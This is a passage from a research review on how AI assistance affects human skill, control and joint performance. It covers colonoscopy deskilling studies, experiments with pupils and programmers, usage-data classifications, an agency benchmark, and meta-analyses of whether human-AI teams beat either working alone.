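In Poland, unaided detection fell by 6.0 points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5. A switch-off test that compared only the days with and without AI would have shown a gain of 2.9 points from AI, even though detection with AI was 3.1 points lower than before AI was introduced. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have overestimated the benefit of AI in this way, if the doctors' unaided work had already got worse. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that this depends on whether the doctors in each trial's control group had used AI before.

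The fall may not be due to AI, since the study compared two periods and had no group of doctors who never used it. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, or busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the fall, but Zhou notes that the study had no record of how long doctors spent examining the bowel. Detection also fell most at the two centres where it had been highest, so their earlier rates may have been partly luck.

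Even if AI was the cause, the doctors may have kept their skill but made less effort on days without AI. The Norwegian study offers some support for this. Its doctors had stopped using AI by the time Pedersen and colleagues retested them, and neither group had become clearly better or worse. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may fade once the AI is gone.

The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so a modest loss fits both sets of results. The Norwegian study also excluded small polyps, which doctors may be more likely to miss. Its inexperienced doctors had an average of 17 months between the first and last phases, so ordinary learning could have offset a loss. Three of them contributed only 14 to 25 colonoscopies to the last phase. Neither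 study had a comparison group that worked without AI throughout.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both colonoscopy studies, told Scientific American that the effect needs confirmation and has no established remedy yet. Randomly assigning endoscopists to start and stop using AI at different times would separate AI's effect on their skill from the effects of changes in patients and workload.

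### Pupils who practised with a chatbot

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes the risk that experts lose a skill from the risk that beginners never acquire it. The second risk is easier to study, because researchers can teach people something new and test them soon afterwards.

*Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports a randomised field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. During practice sessions covering about 15% of the maths curriculum, some pupils used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT. Others used GPT Tutor, which had instructions designed to protect learning, and a control group had neither. Both tools ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

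Pupils' practice scores were 48% higher with GPT Base than in the control group, and 127% higher with GPT Tutor. On a later test without AI, pupils who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the control group, which is a negative skilling effect. Pupils who had used GPT Tutor largely avoided this loss, but their advantage in practice did not lead to a similar advantage on the test. Practice scores were therefore a poor measure of what pupils had learned.

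Pupils were randomly assigned to GPT Base, so the harm can't be explained by weaker pupils choosing it. Why GPT Base did harm is less clear. Pupils may have practised less because they asked for answers, or they may have learned some mistakes, since PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes them copying flawed answers. Pupils misjudged how much they had learned, so asking them would not have revealed the problem.

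### Programmers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library none of them had used. All could search the web, and a randomly chosen half also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, or about 15% of the marks, although the paper reports 17%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group was not clearly faster either. Programmers without AI ran into a median of three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Shen and Tamkin think solving these errors taught the programmers without AI how the library works.

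They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
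| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked about the code | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The groups are tiny, and people chose how to work. Those who asked about concepts may have been better or more curious programmers to begin with. The table therefore suggests habits to test but doesn't show that adopting them would protect learning. A follow-up could randomly assign people to an assistant that only explains or one that only writes code.

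The main result comes from a randomised experiment, but it covers about an hour of work and a quiz taken straight afterwards, so it doesn't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a few more days. Participants earned a flat fee and were told to finish as fast as possible, so they had less reason to learn the library than someone who would need it at work. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, describes them as mostly junior, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

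The pilot studies also showed how hard it is to keep people from using AI when measuring their unaided skill. In the first pilot, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway. After stricter warnings, about 25% still did. Shen and Tamkin then moved to another recruitment platform, where they could check screen recordings. Without such checks, a test of unaided skill may partly measure how well people use AI.

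Researchers also have to decide which skills still matter. In the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported that with AI they read documentation less often, learned new languages less, and spent less effort breaking problems into parts. According to the paper, nobody knows whether this last skill is important for directing an AI. Forgetting a command that the AI always gets right may do little harm, but losing the ability to debug would make it harder to catch the AI's errors.

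### Measuring who is in control

A user can keep a skill but stop using it. To measure control, researchers can record who set the goal, where the final answer came from, what happened when the user overruled the AI, and whether the user could do the task without it.

A user's goal is easiest to check if the user writes it down before opening the tool, along with what would count as a good result. Graders who don't know which users had the AI can then compare the finished work with that statement. A change in the goal isn't necessarily a loss of control, since a good adviser may persuade someone to want something better. Asking users afterwards whether they noticed and endorsed the change helps to distinguish good advice from a loss of control.

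Logs of typing and pasting are a start for tracing where an answer came from. But in Shen and Tamkin's study, a keystroke log would have counted AI code that people retyped as their own work, even though those people did no better on the quiz than people who pasted the code.

A stronger method is to record what the AI would have recommended even when the user doesn't see it. Wang and Baiocchi call a decision "yielding" if the user would have disagreed with a hidden recommendation but follows it when it is shown. Nobody can observe both versions of one decision, but random assignment reveals how common yielding is. If nobody rejects an answer just because it came from the AI, then

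$$\text{share yielding} = \text{agreement when shown} - \text{agreement when hidden}.$$

Dividing the gain in accuracy by this share gives the average gain per yielded decision. Suppose people who have never had the AI agree with its hidden answers on 70% of yes-or-no cases. First-time users agree on 85% and are 6 points more accurate than people without the AI. They yield on 15% of cases and gain $6/15 = 0.4$ per yielded decision, so seven in ten of the changes are improvements. Regular users agree on 95% and are 5 points more accurate than people without the AI. They yield more often, on 25% of cases, but only six in ten of the changes are improvements.

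This calculation works best when there are two options. In the sepsis study, doctors who saw a poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it, and the formula would miss that influence.

How often users overrule the AI is a weak measure of their control unless researchers also report how often those users were right. The dermatology physicians stuck to their own answer in 92 cases where either they or the AI had been right, but not both. They were right in 31 of those cases (34%) and rejected a correct answer from the AI in the other 61. A falling override rate could mean that users have stopped checking the AI's answers or that the AI has improved. Researchers could tell which by having users review a fixed set of cases with known AI errors every few months.

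Regular unaided tests can measure whether people still have the skills to do without the AI, but their willingness to do without it needs to be recorded separately. Many developers in METR's follow-up trial held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, but that doesn't show they were unable to do them. An organisation that depends on its staff as a backup should also measure how long the work takes without the tool, since a nurse or engineer working at half the speed may not be able to keep up during an outage.

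### Automation and augmentation in usage data

Controlled studies are small, whereas AI companies hold records of millions of conversations. Anthropic's Economic Index uses a language model to sort conversations with Claude by how the person and the AI share the work. Its classification comes from *Which Economic Tasks Are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025):

| Label | Pattern | What the user does |
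|---|---|---|
| Automation | Directive | Hands over a task with little further interaction |
| Automation | Feedback loop | Reports results or error messages back until the task is done |
| Augmentation | Task iteration | Refines the work together with the AI |
| Augmentation | Learning | Asks for knowledge or explanations |
| Augmentation | Validation | Asks the AI to check or improve the user's own work |

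In the first edition, from early 2025, 57% of conversations counted as augmentation and 43% as automation. Here "augmentation" describes the form of a conversation, whereas in tests of complementarity it means that the person did better than they would have alone. The records contain no score for the person alone, usually no correct answer, and nothing about what the user did after closing the chat.

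A conversation labelled "validation" may end with the AI talking someone out of a correct diagnosis, and one labelled "directive" may produce a draft that an expert then checks line by line. The programmers who repeatedly asked the AI to fix or check their code would fall partly under validation, yet they had the lowest quiz scores in Shen and Tamkin's study. Changes in the overall shares are also hard to interpret, because a rise in automation could mean that existing users are handing over more work or that new users have arrived with different tasks.

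*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a broader limit, which it calls the stock–formation gap. Usage records show people applying skills they already have, but not whether they or the next generation are forming new ones. Controlled studies can measure learning, but only for a few people at a time. A company could connect the two kinds of evidence by randomly giving users different versions of its assistant, inviting a random sample of them to take short tests without AI help, and comparing the results between versions.

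### Testing whether models preserve users' agency

Developers can also test the assistant's behaviour. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) scores models on six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, not manipulating the user's values, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning and keeping social boundaries. Language models write the users' messages and grade the replies. Support for users' agency was low to moderate overall and varied by behaviour. Of the models tested, Anthropic's scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, a weakness not visible in the overall score alone.

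Such a benchmark can compare many models quickly and catch a decline before release. But it scores only the model's responses and doesn't measure how they affect users. A user may ignore an invitation to learn or skip a question about their goals. The simulated messages may also differ from real ones, as they did in the studies of simulated users.

Bastani and colleagues tested an assistant's effect on people by giving pupils two versions built on the same model, one designed to encourage learning, and then measuring what the pupils could do alone. The same approach could test an assistant that leaves important decisions to its users, by checking months later whether they still make those decisions well without it. At least one group should be free to switch between versions, because pupils who find the version designed for learning tiresome can usually open an ordinary chatbot instead.

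## Judging one result against all the evidence so far

A single study may find a joint gain because of its task, its participants or luck. To see how unusual a result is, researchers can compare it with a meta-analysis, which averages many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The same three researchers have produced two large meta-analyses of people working with AI.

### The first synthesis

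Vaccaro and colleagues looked for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported all three scores. They kept 74 of 5,126 papers, with 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. One experiment can give several effect sizes if it tests several kinds of help or measures several outcomes, so they grouped effect sizes by experiment to keep a study with many measures from dominating the analysis.

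On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, 95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever of the two, the person or the AI, did better alone (g = −0.23, 95% interval −0.39 to −0.07).

Teams did worst on decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, with a g of −0.27 against the better of the human or the AI working alone. On creation tasks, where people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, g was +0.19. MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), a press release about the study, describes creative collaborations as "often better than the best of humans or AI working independently". The evidence for that is thin, with 34 effect sizes and an interval from −0.09 to 0.48, so there may be no gain. The evidence is stronger that creation tasks went better than decision tasks.

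*Confirmation bias* points out that the loss was not consistent over time. Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall gain or loss among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Newer AI might therefore have been eliminating the loss, but the first synthesis included too few studies of generative AI to tell.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover only generative AI and leave most of the work to AI agents:

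1. The researchers started with 1,759 records from database searches and earlier reviews.
2. An agent follows citations to and from every paper that qualifies, which had produced 15,495 records by 26 October 2026.
3. A second agent screens titles and abstracts. It passed 2,403 papers.
4. A third reads the full papers. It accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes from 451 experiments.

The process repeats as new papers appear, so anyone who cites its results should give the date.

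The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages (screening, full-text review and extraction), which they call a sanity check, not a formal reliability study. An agent built on a different company's model checked 30 more at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes.

Finding no errors in 30 papers is encouraging, but up to about 10% of the papers, or some 40 of the 420, could still have errors. The checks are even weaker at detecting missed studies. If just 1% of the papers the screening agent rejected should have been included, the analysis would be missing about 130 papers. A random sample of 30 would contain about 25 rejected papers, but probably none of those 130.

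### What the update found

| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Experiments | 106 | 451 |
| Experiments that measured the AI alone | 106 | 54 |
| Effect sizes | 370 | 1,955 |
| g against the person alone | 0.64 | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| g against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |

The two analyses share almost no studies, so the second is a real test of the first, although the same team designed both. The second analysis found the same pattern. The difference between −0.23 and −0.35 could easily be chance, so it isn't clear that teams have fallen further behind, but generative AI hasn't closed the gap either.

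The first analysis required studies to measure how well the AI performed alone. The second also accepted studies without that measurement, and only 12% of its experiments and 9% of its effect sizes (171 of 1,955) included it. The other 397 experiments can test only for augmentation.

The figures of 0.53 and −0.35 therefore come from largely different experiments. The 54 experiments that measured the AI alone may not be typical, for instance if researchers tend to include that measurement when they expect the AI to do well. The loss also shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 when eight outlying experiments are removed, though it is still larger than chance would likely produce.

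The estimated average gain over people alone may be too high. In both analyses, smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. Neither analysis found clear evidence of this problem in the comparison with the person or the AI alone, whichever performed better. The update also excludes preprints, so results for the newest models reach it late.

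### Where a new result falls

The experiments' results vary far more than chance can explain. Meta-analysts measure this with $I^2$, the share of the variation that doesn't come from sampling error. For the comparison between human-AI teams and the better of the person or the AI working alone, $I^2$ was 97.7% in the 2024 meta-analysis and 93.8% in the 2026 one.

The interval from −0.52 to −0.18 covers the uncertainty in the average, and single experiments vary much more widely. We can estimate their spread by treating the 54 experiments as equally important and multiplying the standard error of the average by the square root of 54:

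$$\sqrt{54} \times \frac{0.52 - 0.18}{2 \times 2.0} \approx 0.62.$$

If results follow a bell curve, about 95% of experiments fall between −1.6 and +0.9, and a little over a quarter are above zero. It is therefore unusual, but not anomalous, for a team to beat both the person and the AI. In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, for example, people using the assistant outperformed the assistant alone with all three model sizes.

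To compare a new study with earlier ones, we first need to express its result in the same units. The team at the start of this report scored 78%, while the person alone scored 70% and the AI alone scored 80%. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 15 points, g is 8/15 = 0.53 against the person and −2/15 = −0.13 against the AI. The tool helps people as much as the average tool does, and the team falls short of the AI by less than usual. If the users were more alike and the standard deviation were 7.5 points, both values of g would double, so it helps to report the differences in percentage points too.

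The 16- and 24-point gains that Riedl and Weidmann call "synergy" are measured against people alone, so they should be compared with the 0.53, which has the same baseline, and not with the −0.35.

A surprising result from a small study should also move our expectations less than one from a large study. A standard way to allow for this is to average the new result with the earlier evidence:

$$\text{estimate} = w \times \text{new result} + (1-w) \times \text{earlier average}, \qquad w = \frac{0.62^2}{0.62^2 + \text{SE}^2},$$

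where SE is the new study's standard error. Suppose a study finds a g of +0.30 against the better of the two. With 22 people in each of two groups, the standard error is about 0.3 and the estimate falls to +0.18. With eight people in each, the standard error is 0.5 and the estimate falls to +0.05. If enough earlier studies used a similar task and similar users, their average is a better starting point than the average of everything.

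### What goes with better results

Both meta-analyses also looked for features that successful experiments share.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Person or AI stronger alone | Against the better of the two, +0.46 when the person was stronger and −0.54 when the AI was | Wide lead over the person alone when the AI was stronger, but not when the person was |
| Division of labour | No clear difference, but only four effect sizes | Better results against both baselines |
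| Explanations | No clear difference | Larger gain over the person alone |
| Type of participant | No clear difference | Smaller gain for crowdworkers |

The most encouraging result in the 2024 study was for people who outperformed the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggested that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust themselves. The update gives this less support. When the person is better than the AI, the team has to beat the person to beat the better of the two, and in the newer studies teams had no wide lead over the person.

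People gain more from a stronger AI, but this may be mostly substitution, with the AI's answers replacing their own. If a person scores 60 alone, the AI scores 80 and the team scores 70, the person gains ten points even though the team does worse than the AI alone. In the 2026 data, both the AI's lead over people and this larger gain were concentrated in decision tasks.

These associations don't show what would happen if a designer changed one of the features. Researchers didn't assign explanations or crowdworkers to experiments at random, and the features overlap. Studies with explanations may also have used better models or easier tasks. Bansal's team randomly varied explanations within one experiment and found that they brought no clear improvement over showing the AI's confidence. That is stronger evidence about explanations than a comparison between studies.

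Division of labour is the most promising of the four because it was associated with better results against both baselines. But researchers probably divide the work when a task splits neatly into parts that suit people and parts that suit AI. The p-value for the comparison with the better of people alone or AI alone was 0.031, and Vaccaro and colleagues didn't correct for testing many features, so this result could be due to chance. A convincing test would randomly assign people either to divide a task with the AI or to work on all of it with the AI's advice.

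### Whether the better of the two is the right bar

Some researchers object that a useful tool can fail this test. The most practical objection concerns cost. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, subtract the cost of working together from the complementarity effect $CE$, which is the team's lead over the better of the two:

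$$\text{net gain} = CE - \lambda c.$$

Here $c$ is the extra cost, and $\lambda$ is the smallest improvement an institution would accept per unit of cost. Suppose a team makes three fewer errors per 100 cases than the AI but needs ten extra hours. If an hour has to prevent at least 0.2 errors to be worthwhile, the net gain is 3 − 2 = 1 error. If it has to prevent 0.5, there is a net loss of 5 − 3 = 2 errors. One of the paper's examples is a forensic lab where an examiner and a voice-recognition tool nearly always agree. Further rounds of joint checking add little accuracy, but they delay cases, and the examiner has to document each round well enough to defend it in court.

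This objection adds a condition to the test instead of replacing it. However, a team that fails the test may still be the best choice if, for example, it matches the accuracy of the better of the person and the AI working alone in half the time.

Another objection is that the AI may not be allowed to act alone. Vaccaro and colleagues themselves accept the person alone as the baseline where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. That baseline is right for deciding whether to provide the tool, because a court that can't hand its decisions to an AI can only choose between a judge with the tool and a judge without it. But the AI's score is still useful. If the AI alone would be right 90% of the time and judges using it are right 85% of the time, the court knows that better ways of presenting the advice could gain at least five percentage points.

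The test also compares the team only with its own members, so a team can pass with a low score. A team that scores 50% passes if the person scores 40% and the AI 45%, while a team that matches a perfect AI fails. Averages can also hide cases where the team did worse than one of its members. Suppose the person's errors on two cases are 0 and 10, the AI's are 10 and 0, and the team's are 1 and 1. The team's average error is 1, compared with 5 for the person and 5 for the AI, but on each case either the person or the AI had no error. Where individual errors matter, Ferrario therefore recommends the stricter comparison with the oracle ceiling.

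Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* that benchmarks which pit AI against people steer AI developers towards replacing people, and that evaluators should ask how much more people can achieve with AI. That question is about augmentation, but the first trial they propose would also answer the stricter question of whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Software developers would fix real issues alone, with an AI in real time, or with an AI working separately, and the AI would also attempt the issues alone. Researchers would test the developers' unaided skill before and after.

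### A bar that rises with every model

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gave people drafts from AI models of different strengths for consulting, data analysis and management tasks. People raised the grades of the weaker models' drafts from about 3.3 to 3.7 up to about 4.3, and lowered those of the strongest models' drafts from 5 to 6 down to about 4.3. The teams therefore passed the test only with the weaker models, even though their finished work was equally good with the strongest ones.

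*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* shows how this can happen even if people use AI fairly well. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate a number from pieces of evidence, some of which they share. The person gives more weight to the more accurate estimate but, like the radiologists, treats the two as independent. The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where the person knows a fifth of the AI's evidence and nothing else. The person's average squared error without the AI is set to 1.

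| Strength of the AI's evidence, compared with the person's | AI alone | Team | Team with an ideal user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| Twice | 0.500 | 0.422 | 0.418 |
| Three times | 0.333 | 0.325 | 0.314 |
| Four times | 0.250 | 0.264 | 0.247 |

As the AI improves, it helps the person more, but the team's lead over the AI shrinks and then disappears. By the last row, the AI has four fifths of the evidence the person has, so even an ideal user could add almost nothing. The paper finds that with more overlap, a weak AI can make people perform worse than they did alone. It concludes that the AI alone eventually outperforms the team unless people get better at using it. This conclusion depends on the person having little evidence the AI lacks, so a user who can examine the patient may keep an advantage for longer.

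People's own accuracy changes with practice too, which is why Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target".

A rising standard is inconvenient but fair, because a hospital choosing a system today has to choose among today's options, not last year's weaker models. Since the standard keeps changing, a claim of complementarity needs a date and a model version.

According to *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, a person who overrides a modern engine's moves may mostly add errors, but people can still be useful in setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions. A test that scores only individual moves would miss these contributions, so researchers would have to compare whole projects with and without a person in charge.

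### Complementarity as evidence of a reliable process

Ferrario and colleagues argue that complementarity should not be the goal. They consider a patient who receives a diagnosis from a doctor using AI, and ask what reason the patient has to accept it. The patient can't check the diagnosis, and nobody can calculate a complementarity score for a case whose answer is still unknown.

The answer draws on reliabilism, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right. Here, the process is the doctor and the AI working together under a fixed procedure. A record of outperforming both the doctor alone and the AI alone is evidence that this process is reliable. Other evidence includes sound validation, a well-chosen prediction target, trained users, and a system for monitoring errors and updates.

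Ferrario and colleagues call complementarity "evidential rather than constitutive", meaning that it is evidence of a human-AI team's reliability but not part of what makes the team reliable. It is neither necessary nor sufficient, since a doctor who always defers to a perfect AI is reliable without outperforming it, and two poor performers can beat their separate scores and still be unreliable. They advise regulators not to require complementarity, because developers would then optimise for a pass-or-fail comparison between the team and its members and neglect everything else.

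This argument handles the perfect AI and the patient's problem well, but it is less helpful when the evidence conflicts. It gives no general rule for weighing the lack of a joint gain against good training and documentation, so an institution could use its paperwork to excuse a reviewer who makes the AI's answers worse. A process can also be reliable without any human judgment. The doctor who always defers to the AI is reliable only because the AI is, and the patient might reasonably want to know that.

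### What goes unseen without the bar

The main argument for keeping the bar is that without it, a tool can look helpful while its users add nothing. In the study by Shi and colleagues, raters who received partly completed tasks became more accurate overall but corrected fewer of the AI's errors. On questions about different cultures, the AI had filled in 96% of the subtasks, and in 86.5% of sessions it left none for the rater to answer. When reviewing detailed plans for a household robot, raters became better at approving safe plans, but their accuracy on unsafe ones fell from 89.7% to 84.9%. People review such plans to catch the unsafe ones, and comparing average accuracy with and without help would have hidden this decline.

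Vaccaro told MIT Sloan that many organisations "may be overestimating the effectiveness of their current systems". Most of the experiments in the 2026 analysis couldn't reveal such an overestimate because they didn't include a score for the AI alone. That score is usually the cheapest of the three to obtain when the AI can attempt the whole task, since it requires no extra participants. An organisation can collect it and still have a person make the final decision, for reasons of cost or accountability.
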